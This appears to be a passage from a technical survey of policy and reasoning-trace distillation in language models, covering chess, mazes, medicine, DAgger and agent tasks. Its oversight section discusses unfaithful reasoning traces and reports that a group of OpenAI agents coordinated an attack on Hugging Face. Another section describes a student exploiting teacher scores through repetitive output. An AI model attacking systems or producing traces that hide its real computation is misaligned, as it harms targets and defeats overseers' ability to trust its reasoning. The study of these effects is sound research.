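This quantity, summed over a trace, is the loss used in trace distillation, measured in bits. A pretrained student can already predict most of a trace. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives nine tokens in ten a probability of 0.98 and the tenth a probability of 0.1. The first nine carry 0.03 bits each and the tenth carries 3.3, for an average of 0.36 bits per token. A trace of 5,355 tokens, the average length in DeepSeek's collection, would then carry about 1,900 bits, compared with a ceiling of 92,000. The same reasoning applies to any fluent text. Even 1,900 bits is far more than the answer alone provides, since an AIME answer between 0 and 999 carries at most 10 bits.

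Some of those bits are useless to the student, because a teacher's choice of "so" over "therefore" can be as surprising as a clever substitution. In their survey, Yu and colleagues describe several conflicting methods for finding the tokens worth learning. Some train only on the tokens with the highest loss, while another trains only on tokens to which the student already assigns high probability. They warn that loss and probability alone can't separate hard reasoning steps from noise.

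Atari labels also carry less information than their ceiling allows because the frames are so repetitive, although Rusu's soft targets carried more than the name of one action. Ceilings are therefore a poor way to compare datasets. An Atari student's 500 hours of play and the thousand traces of *s1* are very different datasets, but their ceilings are similar, at 113 million bits and about 92 million bits.

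A DQN computes action values from pixels in a single pass through its network, so a student network can do the same. When a teacher works through many steps before each move, the student's task is harder because the action label leaves those steps out.

### A chess engine's search in one forward pass

Chess engines are teachers of this kind. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to copy Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. This is not strictly policy distillation, because Stockfish did not learn by reinforcement learning, but the student is trained on the same kind of label.

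"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" used 10 million games from Lichess. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion labels for about 530 million positions, which would have taken 24 years without parallel computing. The student learned to predict which of 128 bins each win percentage fell into. To play, it runs one forward pass for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected value. It doesn't search further ahead, so a single pass has to approximate the result of Stockfish's search.

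These labels carry much more information than a list of best moves. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so naming the best one gives at most 4.9 bits. Labeling every move with a bin gives up to 7 bits per move, or roughly 200 per position. A student with 9 million parameters solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles when trained on move values, while one of the same size trained on best moves solved 65.7%. Most of this advantage seems to come from having more labels, because the gap largely closed when both students trained on the same number of labels.

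The largest student has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. In fast games on Lichess, it was rated 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers also ran a tournament between engines, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself.

| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
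|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9 |
| Student, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Leela's policy network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | Yes | 2711 | 99.8 |

The student recovered much of its teacher's skill, and memorization can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. But the student was still 412 rating points below Stockfish, which would be expected to take about 91% of the points in a match between them. Search during play can add a lot of strength, as it raised Leela's rating by 566 points over its policy network alone.

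Some of the student's weaknesses have causes other than the lack of search. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time and end the game in a draw. It also has trouble finishing won games. The labels give a forced mate in three moves and one in five the same 100% chance of winning, so the student may switch between plans until it draws or even loses. The team added rules to address both problems, including one that lets Stockfish choose among the student's top moves in overwhelmingly won positions. The rating against humans therefore reflects these rules as well as the network.

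A third weakness is more likely to reflect the missing search. A chess National Master who looked at the student's play found occasional tactical mistakes, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish these more severely than humans do. They give two other possible reasons for the student's lower rating against programs: programs don't resign lost games, and humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

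A network's layers run one after another, so their number limits how many dependent steps fit into a forward pass. When the researchers varied the number of layers but kept the parameter count the same, students with 8, 16 or 32 layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, compared with 55% for two layers and 41% for four. Going from 16 to 32 layers brought no improvement.

A language model can get around this limit by writing. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a 64-layer model that writes 5,000 tokens runs 320,000 layers in sequence and can keep intermediate results in the text. *Beyond A\** (2024) applies this to search with Searchformer, a transformer that learned to write out the steps of A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, before giving its plan for a maze or a box-pushing puzzle. Writing out the steps lets Searchformer carry out a search instead of having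 to compress it as the chess student does.

Agents that use websites allow a direct comparison of the two signals, because recordings of a language-model teacher contain both its actions and its reasoning. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on both completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, while a student trained on the same recordings without the reasoning completed 33.6%. Training on reasoning that broke off partway gave worse results than training on none. Students completed 31.0% of the tasks when each block of reasoning was cut after 500 characters, and 26.8% when it was cut after 250.

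### Training on altered traces

If students learn from the steps in a trace, changing the steps should change what they learn. Li, Cao and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, using 4,618 correct solutions that the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for mathematics problems. They altered the solutions in several ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

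| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 54.2 |
| Unaltered traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

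(The paper prints 56.7 for the student before training, but its four scores average 54.2.)

The team concluded that the structure of a trace matters, while the content of individual steps has little effect. Structure here means the order in which the teacher tries an idea, checks it and backtracks. The student trained on shuffled steps copied the teacher's phrasing but not its logic. More than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

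The digit experiments don't support such a strong conclusion. When 70% of the digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, because one random digit in ten is right, while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The correct digit is still the most likely one at every point, so a student could learn good arithmetic from such data by treating the errors as noise. When all the digits are random, the correct digit is no more likely than any other, and the student ends up far worse than before training. A trace with a wrong answer can likewise contain many correct steps. The small differences in the upper rows are also uncertain, since three AIME problems account for most of the gap between the unaltered and wrong-answer traces.

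Trace length also matters. The same student scored 84.8% on MATH-500 when trained on long traces, but 70.4% when trained on short worked solutions. Yu and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that accuracy rises with trace length and then falls, and that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

The exact meaning of a trace in ordinary English is hard to determine, so *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used traces that a program can check. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, and each trace was a log of the A* algorithm. The students had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, and they started from random weights, like Rusu's Atari students. For one set of students, the researchers shuffled the logs between mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but came with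 a log from a different maze.

| Training data | Trained and tested on mazes without loops | Trained and tested on random walls | Trained on random walls, tested on caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – | – |
| Paths with correct logs | 79.9% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Paths with swapped logs | 83.3% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The students trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log, yet they found as many paths as the others and sometimes far more. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the logs help because they are consistent, and that their meaning matters little. When they swapped only some of the logs, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They report largely similar results from fine-tuning a pretrained model, Qwen3 8B.

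*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the maze study, repeated the swap with arithmetic and got a different result. It used iGSM, which generates school-style word problems and records exactly which quantities each answer depends on. The students had 124 million parameters, started from random weights, and trained on problems with up to 15 operations. In the scrambled versions, the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace appear in random order. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and always answering zero would score about 15%.

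| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Swapped traces were no better than no traces here. Students trained on them solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. The chess student is in a similar situation. A network can fit a few dependent steps into one forward pass, but a longer calculation needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results, which a trace about another problem doesn't provide.

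It is unclear why irrelevant traces help so much in mazes. They may just give the student more passes through the network before it has to choose a path. The answer to a maze is also a long sequence of moves, while the answer to an iGSM problem is one number, so the student can work through a maze as it writes the path. This can't fully explain the benefit, because students trained on paths alone could do the same and solved only 10% of the mazes.

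Students trained on traces with 10% of the sentences scrambled did as well as those trained on clean traces, even though none of the scrambled traces passed the checker and a human reader would see nonsense at the start. The names and numbers were still present, and the rest of each trace was intact. Jiang and colleagues, whose audit of student models in medicine is discussed below, cite a similar result for language models by Wadhwa and colleagues (2024), in which distillation still helped when the explanations were shuffled or reduced to a few key tokens.

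The meaning of a reasoning trace therefore matters most when the student needs a written intermediate result to reach the answer. Training on quite damaged traces can still work when the problems are easier or the student only needs to learn a habit of trying and checking.

### Teachers that already know the answer

All these teachers wrote their traces, or ran their searches, to solve a problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) instead trained a teacher to write traces that help a student learn. Their teacher receives both the question and the solution and writes the reasoning that connects them, so it never has to find a solution by exploring.

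The reward depends on how a student model responds to the trace. For a question q, a solution s and a trace t,

$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

$$r^{\text{SS}} = \operatorname{avg}\{\ln \pi_S(s \mid t, q)\} + \alpha \min\{\ln \pi_S(s \mid t, q)\}$$

$$r^{\text{KL}} = \operatorname{avg}\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T(t \mid s, q)\,\|\,\pi_S(t \mid q))\} + \alpha \max\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T(t \mid s, q)\,\|\,\pi_S(t \mid q))\}$$

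The first term is high when the student, given the trace, assigns high probability to every token of the solution. Alone, it would reward the teacher for copying the solution into the trace. The second term penalizes this by comparing the predictions of the teacher, which is given the solution, with those of the student, which is given only the question and the trace so far. The divergence is large at a step that makes sense only to someone who knows the answer. Because of the minimum and maximum, one bad step lowers the reward even in a long trace that is otherwise easy to follow.

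Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems from the Berkeley team's dataset. They compared its raw traces with DeepSeek-R1 traces that another model had tidied up. The figures are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

| Student | Before training | R1's traces | The 7B teacher's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 traces | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
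| 7B, 17,000 traces | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32B, 1,000 traces | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32B, 17,000 traces | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

A small teacher could thus improve a student more than four times its size. The small teacher's advantage over R1 is clearest with 1,000 traces. With 17,000 traces, a single AIME problem accounts for more than half of the 32B student's lead.

The reward also seems to identify useful traces. Before the reinforcement learning began, the team had the teacher write 16 traces for each problem, ranked them by reward, and trained 16 students, one on each rank. The students' scores correlated with the ranking at above 0.89. The top set alone gave 90% of the improvement that R1's traces did. R1's low-scoring traces often mentioned tools the student doesn't have, such as a calculator, or contained small jokes.

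The trained teacher could also explain a type of problem it had never trained on. In the countdown task, a model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. Students that learned from the teacher's explanations did better on this task than a model trained directly on it by reinforcement learning.

Giving a teacher the answer doesn't always help. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compares several ways of producing traces, using teachers that were prompted but not specially trained. Students benefited when the researchers kept the teacher's own traces and used the known answer to correct or replace the wrong ones. They did worse when every trace was an explanation of a given answer. Cetin's second reward term may prevent this problem, since it discourages steps that depend on knowing the answer. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) makes the related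 point that improving a derivation's content need not make it a better target for a particular student.

The Atari procedure has no counterpart to this, since nothing in the training of Rusu's teachers rewarded them for being easy to copy.

### What an overseer can read

Before training begins, a person or a program can search reasoning traces for dangerous instructions or bad arguments, while a recording of Atari play shows only what the agent did. But an overseer who reads the training data may still not know what the student will learn from it. The swapped maze logs were readable but contained no information about the maze that the student learned to solve. Training on text can even give a student traits that are never mentioned in the text, which is more relevant to the student's goals than the maze result is.

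The traces may not show how the teacher reached its answer either. Cetin's teacher has already seen the solution but writes as though it were working the problem out. Other traces may also be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect the computation that produced the answer. Puduppully and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that traces can leave out important influences on an answer. Investigators already depend on traces, however. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research used the raw traces of a large group of OpenAI agents to study how the agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face.

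Faithfulness is hard to measure, so many studies check something simpler, such as whether the trace is a valid derivation or whether its statements are true. Neither is the same as faithfulness, because a model can write a valid proof that it didn't use to reach its answer, and a mistaken step can accurately describe a mistaken computation. Still, a trace that doesn't lead to the answer can't be a complete account of how the model found it.

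By this test, traces become less reliable as problems get harder. Among the correct answers from Puduppully's students trained on clean traces, 0.5% had an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. In about half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, a reader could find the errors only by comparing the trace with the problem. Valmeekam's maze students declined too, with valid logs for 87.9% of their correct paths within the range of lengths they had trained on but only 51.8% on the longest problems.

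Reinforcement learning after distillation can widen the gap between correct paths and valid logs. In the mazes with random walls, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The decline isn't inevitable, since validity stayed at around 98% in the mazes without loops. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against reading traces as reasoning, points out that this training usually rewards only the final answer, regardless of the text before it.

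These students were small and worked on artificial problems. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined a more typical case. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for medical exam questions, and had another language model, Kimi-K2.6, check each step for factual errors. A clinical expert also judged 150 steps without knowing which model had written them.

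| | Before distillation | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, majority of 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Steps with errors, according to Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with errors, according to the clinician | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The student's answers improved, but its explanations got worse. Selecting for correct answers doesn't fix this, because the error rate in the explanations rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training. The team traced most of the improvement in answers to questions on which the right option had already been the student's second choice. Distillation made that option the first choice, which doesn't require learning the medical facts in the teacher's explanation. The student did learn to write in the teacher's smoother, more expert style.

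Other language models that judged the steps disagreed about how many contained errors, but all found an increase. The increase was smaller in larger students, with the error rate rising from 22.8% to 30.6% at 32 billion parameters. Training improved the steps of Mistral-7B, a weaker model. Jiang and colleagues limit their claim to cases like medicine, where a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked, and say their tests on mathematics and school science show where the effect stops.

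The paper states that its audit measures factual accuracy, and that a student's steps could be wrong and still faithful. It cites two 2024 studies, by Li and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, as evidence that distillation can increase accuracy while reducing faithfulness, especially in smaller students.

Evidence from a distilled student's attention is more encouraging. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) examines thought anchors, sentences in a trace with an unusually large influence on the reasoning that follows. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned from the traces of DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. The researchers then gave both models 128 of the teacher's traces and measured which sentences each attended to most. The student's choices matched the teacher's more closely after distillation than before, so it may have partly inherited how its teacher uses a trace. The paper presents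 this as a first check. Attention shows which sentences a model draws on, but not whether changing them would change its answer.

Researchers studying a network that writes nothing have to rely on this kind of evidence from the start. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a 15-layer network from the Leela project that reaches grandmaster level without search. BT4 works out everything about a position within one forward pass, and an observer can read only the move.

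## Single answers and changing environments

A student can copy its teacher almost perfectly on recorded data and still fail when it acts alone, because its actions affect what it sees next. An early mistake may lead it into a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. This compounding error is the main argument for training students on situations they produce themselves. It matters more when an environment changes in response to the student than when the student writes a single answer.

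### From one mistake to many

Suppose a task takes T = 100 steps, and the student picks the wrong action with probability ε = 0.001 whenever it is in a situation that its teacher would also reach. If the steps were unrelated questions, the student would get 0.1 of them wrong on average. In the worst case, however, the first mistake takes it off the teacher's path for good, and it gets every later step wrong too. The chance that it has left the path by step t is $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$, and adding these chances gives the expected number of wrong steps:

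$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

The exact sum is 4.9 mistakes, 49 times as many as with unrelated questions. The student leaves the path in only 9.5% of attempts, but when it does, it gets about half the steps wrong on average. With 200 steps the sum would be 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound for plain imitation, which trains only on situations the teacher reaches. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the student's total penalty exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε, which is 10 in this example. In some problems the extra penalty does grow with the square of T, so the bound can't be much lower without further assumptions.

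Their alternative is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In the first round, the teacher performs the task and a student trains on the recordings. In each later round, the latest student performs the task, sometimes sharing control with the teacher. The teacher then labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and a new student trains on all the data so far. At the end, the researchers keep the student that does best on validation data. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human teacher and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the teacher, and DAgger did better than earlier methods.

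Practice in bad situations helps only if there is a way out of them. Ross and colleagues express this with a constant u, which later work calls the recoverability parameter. Let $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ be the total remaining cost if the student takes action a in situation s and the teacher $\pi^*$ then takes over. The constant u is a number large enough that

$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u$$

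for every action and every situation the student might reach. It limits how much a single wrong action can cost when a competent player handles everything afterwards. A car that drifts within its lane can steer back, so u is small. If the car goes over a cliff, u may be as large as the number of steps left. After enough rounds, DAgger's extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant that does not grow with T.

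| Method | Largest cost of one wrong action (u) | Bound for T = 100, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Any | 10 |
| DAgger | 1 | 0.1, plus a constant |
| DAgger | 10 | 1, plus a constant |
| DAgger | 100 | 10, plus a constant |

The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. DAgger's ε is the error rate in situations that the successive students reached, which are probably harder than those the teacher reached, so the same network may have a higher ε there.

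### When plain imitation is enough

Plain imitation can sometimes avoid the quadratic cost. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved this for students that minimize the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss used in trace distillation. They consider whole attempts instead of single steps. Until the student first disagrees with the teacher, both are in the same situations, so the chance of a disagreement is the same on the student's attempts as on the teacher's. Call this chance ρ, and let R be the most reward that one attempt can earn. With probability at least 1 − δ,

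$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; R\rho \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where J is expected reward, $\hat\pi$ is the student, n is the number of recorded attempts, and |Π| is the number of policies the student could represent. The number of steps doesn't appear. A student that disagrees with its teacher in 1% of games loses at most 1% of the available reward, whether a game lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a point, then R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

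This is consistent with the earlier bound, which assumes a fixed error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead assume a fixed number of recorded attempts, and a longer attempt contains more examples to learn from.

They prove that no method of querying the teacher during the student's own attempts can improve on plain imitation for every kind of policy. The result requires a deterministic teacher and a student that uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the teacher's policy exactly.

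If the teacher chooses randomly among actions and every step can earn reward, the number of recordings needed may again grow with T². DAgger can't avoid this either. The growth is linear if no single action changes the expected reward by much. A student that can't represent its teacher will make some error it can't remove, and that error may reduce its reward more as the task gets longer.

Querying the teacher can help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the teacher's first move follows a complicated random rule, while the second is easy to learn. A student with only recordings has to master the first move, but one that can query the teacher can get it wrong and learn how to correct the mistake with the second.

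The Atari experiment by Foster and colleagues closely resembles policy distillation. A network with random starting weights learned BeamRider from recordings of a teacher that had the same architecture and was trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers rescaled the rewards so that long games were not worth more than short ones. The student's shortfall stayed level or shrank slightly as the games got longer. But in a task closer to language, where transformers learned to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the teacher's policy becoming more complex as the sequences get longer.

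Of the three conditions, trace distillation clearly meets only the one about shared weights, since a transformer uses the same weights for every token. Its teachers usually sample their tokens, so they aren't deterministic. This matters less in mathematics, because an answer earns at most one point regardless of its length, and the bound for random teachers doesn't grow with T in that case. A more serious problem is that a student with 7 billion parameters probably can't represent the policy of a teacher with 671 billion, so the theory offers no firm guarantee.

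### Why recorded play was enough for Atari

Rusu and colleagues trained their students entirely on the teachers' play, and many matched or beat their teachers. Their experiments come close to Foster's conditions because the students copied a nearly deterministic rule and used the same network for every frame, and the full-size student had its teacher's architecture. But the compressed students may not have been able to represent the teacher's policy, and the smallest ones did score lower on average.

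The random moves in the recordings probably helped too. Each student's data contained about 1.3 million of them, and after each one, the buffer recorded the teacher's action values in a situation the teacher hadn't chosen. The student therefore trained on many small errors and their corrections, which is part of what DAgger provides. Unlike these random errors, however, the student's own mistakes may follow a pattern.

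Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) compared the two sources of data in *Distilling Policy Distillation*. They generated 1,000 small worlds, each a 20-by-20 grid with randomly placed walls, rewards and end points. A teacher learned each world by Q-learning and took 10% of its actions at random. The students all minimized the same loss, which was lower the more closely they matched the teacher's action probabilities, so they differed only in which policy chose the moves during training.

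Students that chose their own moves during training matched the teacher's reward in about a third as many steps as students that followed the teacher's moves. Students that moved at random needed about ten times as many steps as those that chose their own moves. Training on the teacher's moves gave better results only for agreement with the teacher along the teacher's own paths, which matters little once the student acts alone.

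The advantage of student-driven data shrank as the teacher became more random, and disappeared for teachers that were close to uniformly random. This supports the explanation for the Atari students, because a more random teacher visits more of the world, while a nearly deterministic one visits only a small part of it, even if it learned during training what to do elsewhere.

These students were tables with separate entries for every situation, so what they learned in one square didn't help in another. An Atari network can often handle a new frame because the frame resembles ones it has seen. The threefold gain may therefore overstate how much Rusu's students would have gained from their own play. Czarnecki and colleagues leave the effect of neural networks to later work.

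The usual student-driven update also has a flaw. It reduces disagreement in the situations the student has reached, but ignores how the student's actions affect which situations come next. In one small example, the teacher can distinguish two situations that look the same to the student. When the student also learns from reward, its policy cycles without converging. Penalizing each action for the disagreement at the next step restores convergence. The language-model version that Thinking Machines describes also ignores how actions affect later situations.

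### Text that only the model changes

In a game, the program computes the next frame from the player's move. When a language model writes an answer, the next situation is just the old text with one more token:

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t)$$

When a language model reasons toward an answer, nothing outside the model responds to what it writes, so a wrong token can do harm only by affecting what the model writes next. The token stays in the text, where the model can detect the mistake, write "Wait" and try again, which makes the answer longer. In a game such as Space Invaders, actions change the environment, and a player who loses a life can't get it back by thinking further.

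Disagreement with the teacher is also a poor measure of error in text. With an error rate of 0.001 per token, a student would disagree with its teacher at least once in 99.3% of 5,000-token answers. The bound T²ε would be 25,000, which is five times the number of tokens and therefore too large to be useful. R1's students nonetheless solve competition problems, because many different wordings lead to the same answer.

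Some long answers are still hard for a teacher to correct. Li and colleagues, whose study of compatible thinking patterns was mentioned earlier, collected a student's mathematics answers that were longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at several points and had a teacher continue. After the student's first 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher.

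This is close to a direct test of recoverability, although two effects may contribute to the decline. A long, confused opening could mislead the teacher, or the student could be so near its final answer that little remains to change. In either case, handing over to the teacher so late brings almost no benefit. Answers this long are also an unusual sample, and many probably come from problems on which the student was stuck.

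Li and colleagues also varied the maximum length of the student's answers during on-policy distillation. They trained R1-1.5B for 200 steps with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher.

| Maximum length in training | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 500 or 1,000 tokens | Too few scored tokens to learn efficiently |
| 3,000 or 7,000 tokens | Best results |
| 10,000 or 15,000 tokens | No further gain or a decline, with training becoming unstable late on |

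In the run with 15,000 tokens, the student's predictions first became very uncertain at the end of its answers, and over the following updates the uncertainty spread towards the beginning. The teacher's predictions followed a similar pattern. Errors normally compound forward through a single attempt, but here the damage also moved backward from one round of training to the next. Li and colleagues suggest that the teacher gives noisier scores on unfamiliar text, which destabilize the student.

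### High scores for bad text

A teacher's scores can also be consistently higher for bad text. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined this by treating each token's score, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, as a reward. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, R1-1.5B improved from 20.9% to 37.1% on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026. The outcome was very different when Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

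| | Accuracy | Mean length in tokens | Reached the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Qwen3-4B's scores encouraged the student to write long, repetitive responses, although the teacher almost never wrote that way itself. Before any training, Cui and colleagues ranked the student's responses by average score and divided them into ten groups. The responses that Qwen3-4B scored highest were long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. JustRL-1.5B gave its highest scores to shorter responses that were more often correct. Larger teachers from the Qwen3 family, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, led to a failure similar to Qwen3-4B's.

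A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. If the student gives an ordinary token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the score is ln(0.3/0.5), or −0.51. Once a sentence has appeared ten times in a row, both models may give the next repeated token a probability of 0.99, which makes the score zero. The average score over the student's own choices is the negative of the reverse KL, so it can't be above zero, and a loop brings it close to that maximum. A response with 500 ordinary tokens followed by 7,500 repeated ones would average −0.03. The teacher would never have started the loop, but it scores each token given the preceding text.

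The loss curve did not show the failure, because it settled as smoothly in the failed run as in the successful one. The student was learning to do well by the teacher's scores while its answers got worse.

Cui and colleagues tested two remedies. The first ignores every response that reaches the length limit. It raised average accuracy on four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2% with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, although only about a tenth of the responses still contributed to training. The gain was 2.6 points with the 30-billion-parameter teacher and 0.5 with the 8-billion one. The second remedy starts from a student that has already trained on teacher responses. It avoided the collapse entirely and reached 16.4%, partly because that student was stronger from the start. These experiments cover only small models and mathematics, and the remedies specifically target overlong text.

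Training on the student's own text, even when it works, has a limit that training on teacher traces doesn't. In the two successful runs, Cui and colleagues looked for AIME problems that only the trained student could solve. They found none after drawing more samples from the original student and checking solutions by hand. The original student had solved 73 problems at least once, compared with 65 and 63 for the two trained versions. Scoring only the sampled token can make a good answer more frequent, but it can't show the student an answer it never writes. In DAgger, the teacher gives the right action for each situation, even if the student would not have tried it. Scoring the whole vocabulary comes closer to what DAgger does.

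### Tools and environments that respond

An agent with tools alternates between writing and receiving replies. It might read a description of a room, reason about where to look, open a drawer and learn what is inside. Its situation at turn t is the full history of observations o and responses a:

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The student controls only part of this history. If it opens the wrong drawer, the environment's reply also differs from the one the teacher would have received, and both the action and the reply stay in the history.

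In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on ALFWorld, a set of simulated, text-based household tasks with at most 30 turns each. They used on-policy distillation, so the student had already practised on situations it had reached itself, but the KL divergence between teacher and student still rose from turn to turn. For students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 30 billion, it also rose during training, and the success rate fell almost to zero. Larger students learned, but early training was unstable because their divergence over a whole task started at about 1,000, before settling near 60.

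A higher divergence at later turns could mean that the student imitates less well there, or that the teacher has become unsure in unfamiliar situations. Wang and colleagues don't separate the two, and argue that accumulated errors underlie both. They also distinguish multi-turn agent tasks from long reasoning, which adds text while the environment stays the same. An agent changes the environment at every turn, which amplifies its errors. The distinction is reasonable, but Li's unstable runs with 15,000 tokens show that length alone can also cause instability.

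Their remedy is to control how much of a task the student faces. In the front-to-back version, the student acts for only one turn at first, and the limit rises as training continues. The back-to-front version replays the opening of a successful attempt by the teacher and leaves the last turns to the student. The replayed part shrinks until the student performs the whole task. The following success rates are for ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning.

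| Training | 3B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.1% | 54.3% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 65.7% | 75.4% |
| Back to front | 77.9% | 86.4% |
| Front to back | 81.4% | 82.1% |
| Teacher | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Standard on-policy distillation beat supervised fine-tuning by 34 points for the smaller student and 21 for the larger one. Training the student on situations it gets into itself seems to matter a great deal here, as the imitation-learning theory predicts for a student that can't copy its teacher exactly. An agent can still learn something from recordings, as the web agent described earlier did.

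The gradual schedules helped weak students most. Across ALFWorld, a simulated shop and a set of science tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 0.2% with the standard method and 18 to 19% with either schedule. A 4-billion-parameter student went from 27.6% to at most 29.5%, and some settings slightly lowered its score in the shop. Both schedules also cut training time by nearly a third, because early attempts were short.

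Wang and colleagues report that students can surpass their teacher on 121 difficult tasks. The teacher completed 6.6% of them and a back-to-front student completed 20.7%. However, they chose these tasks because the teacher had failed all ten of its earlier attempts, and almost any competent model with different weaknesses would compare well with the teacher on tasks selected this way. A student trained with the standard method also beat the teacher, completing 13.2%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the schedule itself lets a student surpass its teacher.

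Other researchers use more of DAgger. Wang and colleagues cite work by Lauffer and colleagues (2025) in which the student trains only on the teacher's corrective actions after the student's own moves. The student can then copy an example of recovery, whereas a score only shows how unlikely its own action was.

### A teacher that knows something the student can't see

Compounding error starts with imperfect copying, but a student that copies its teacher perfectly can still fail if the teacher relied on information missing from the recordings. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses this problem in models that learn to act by predicting sequences.

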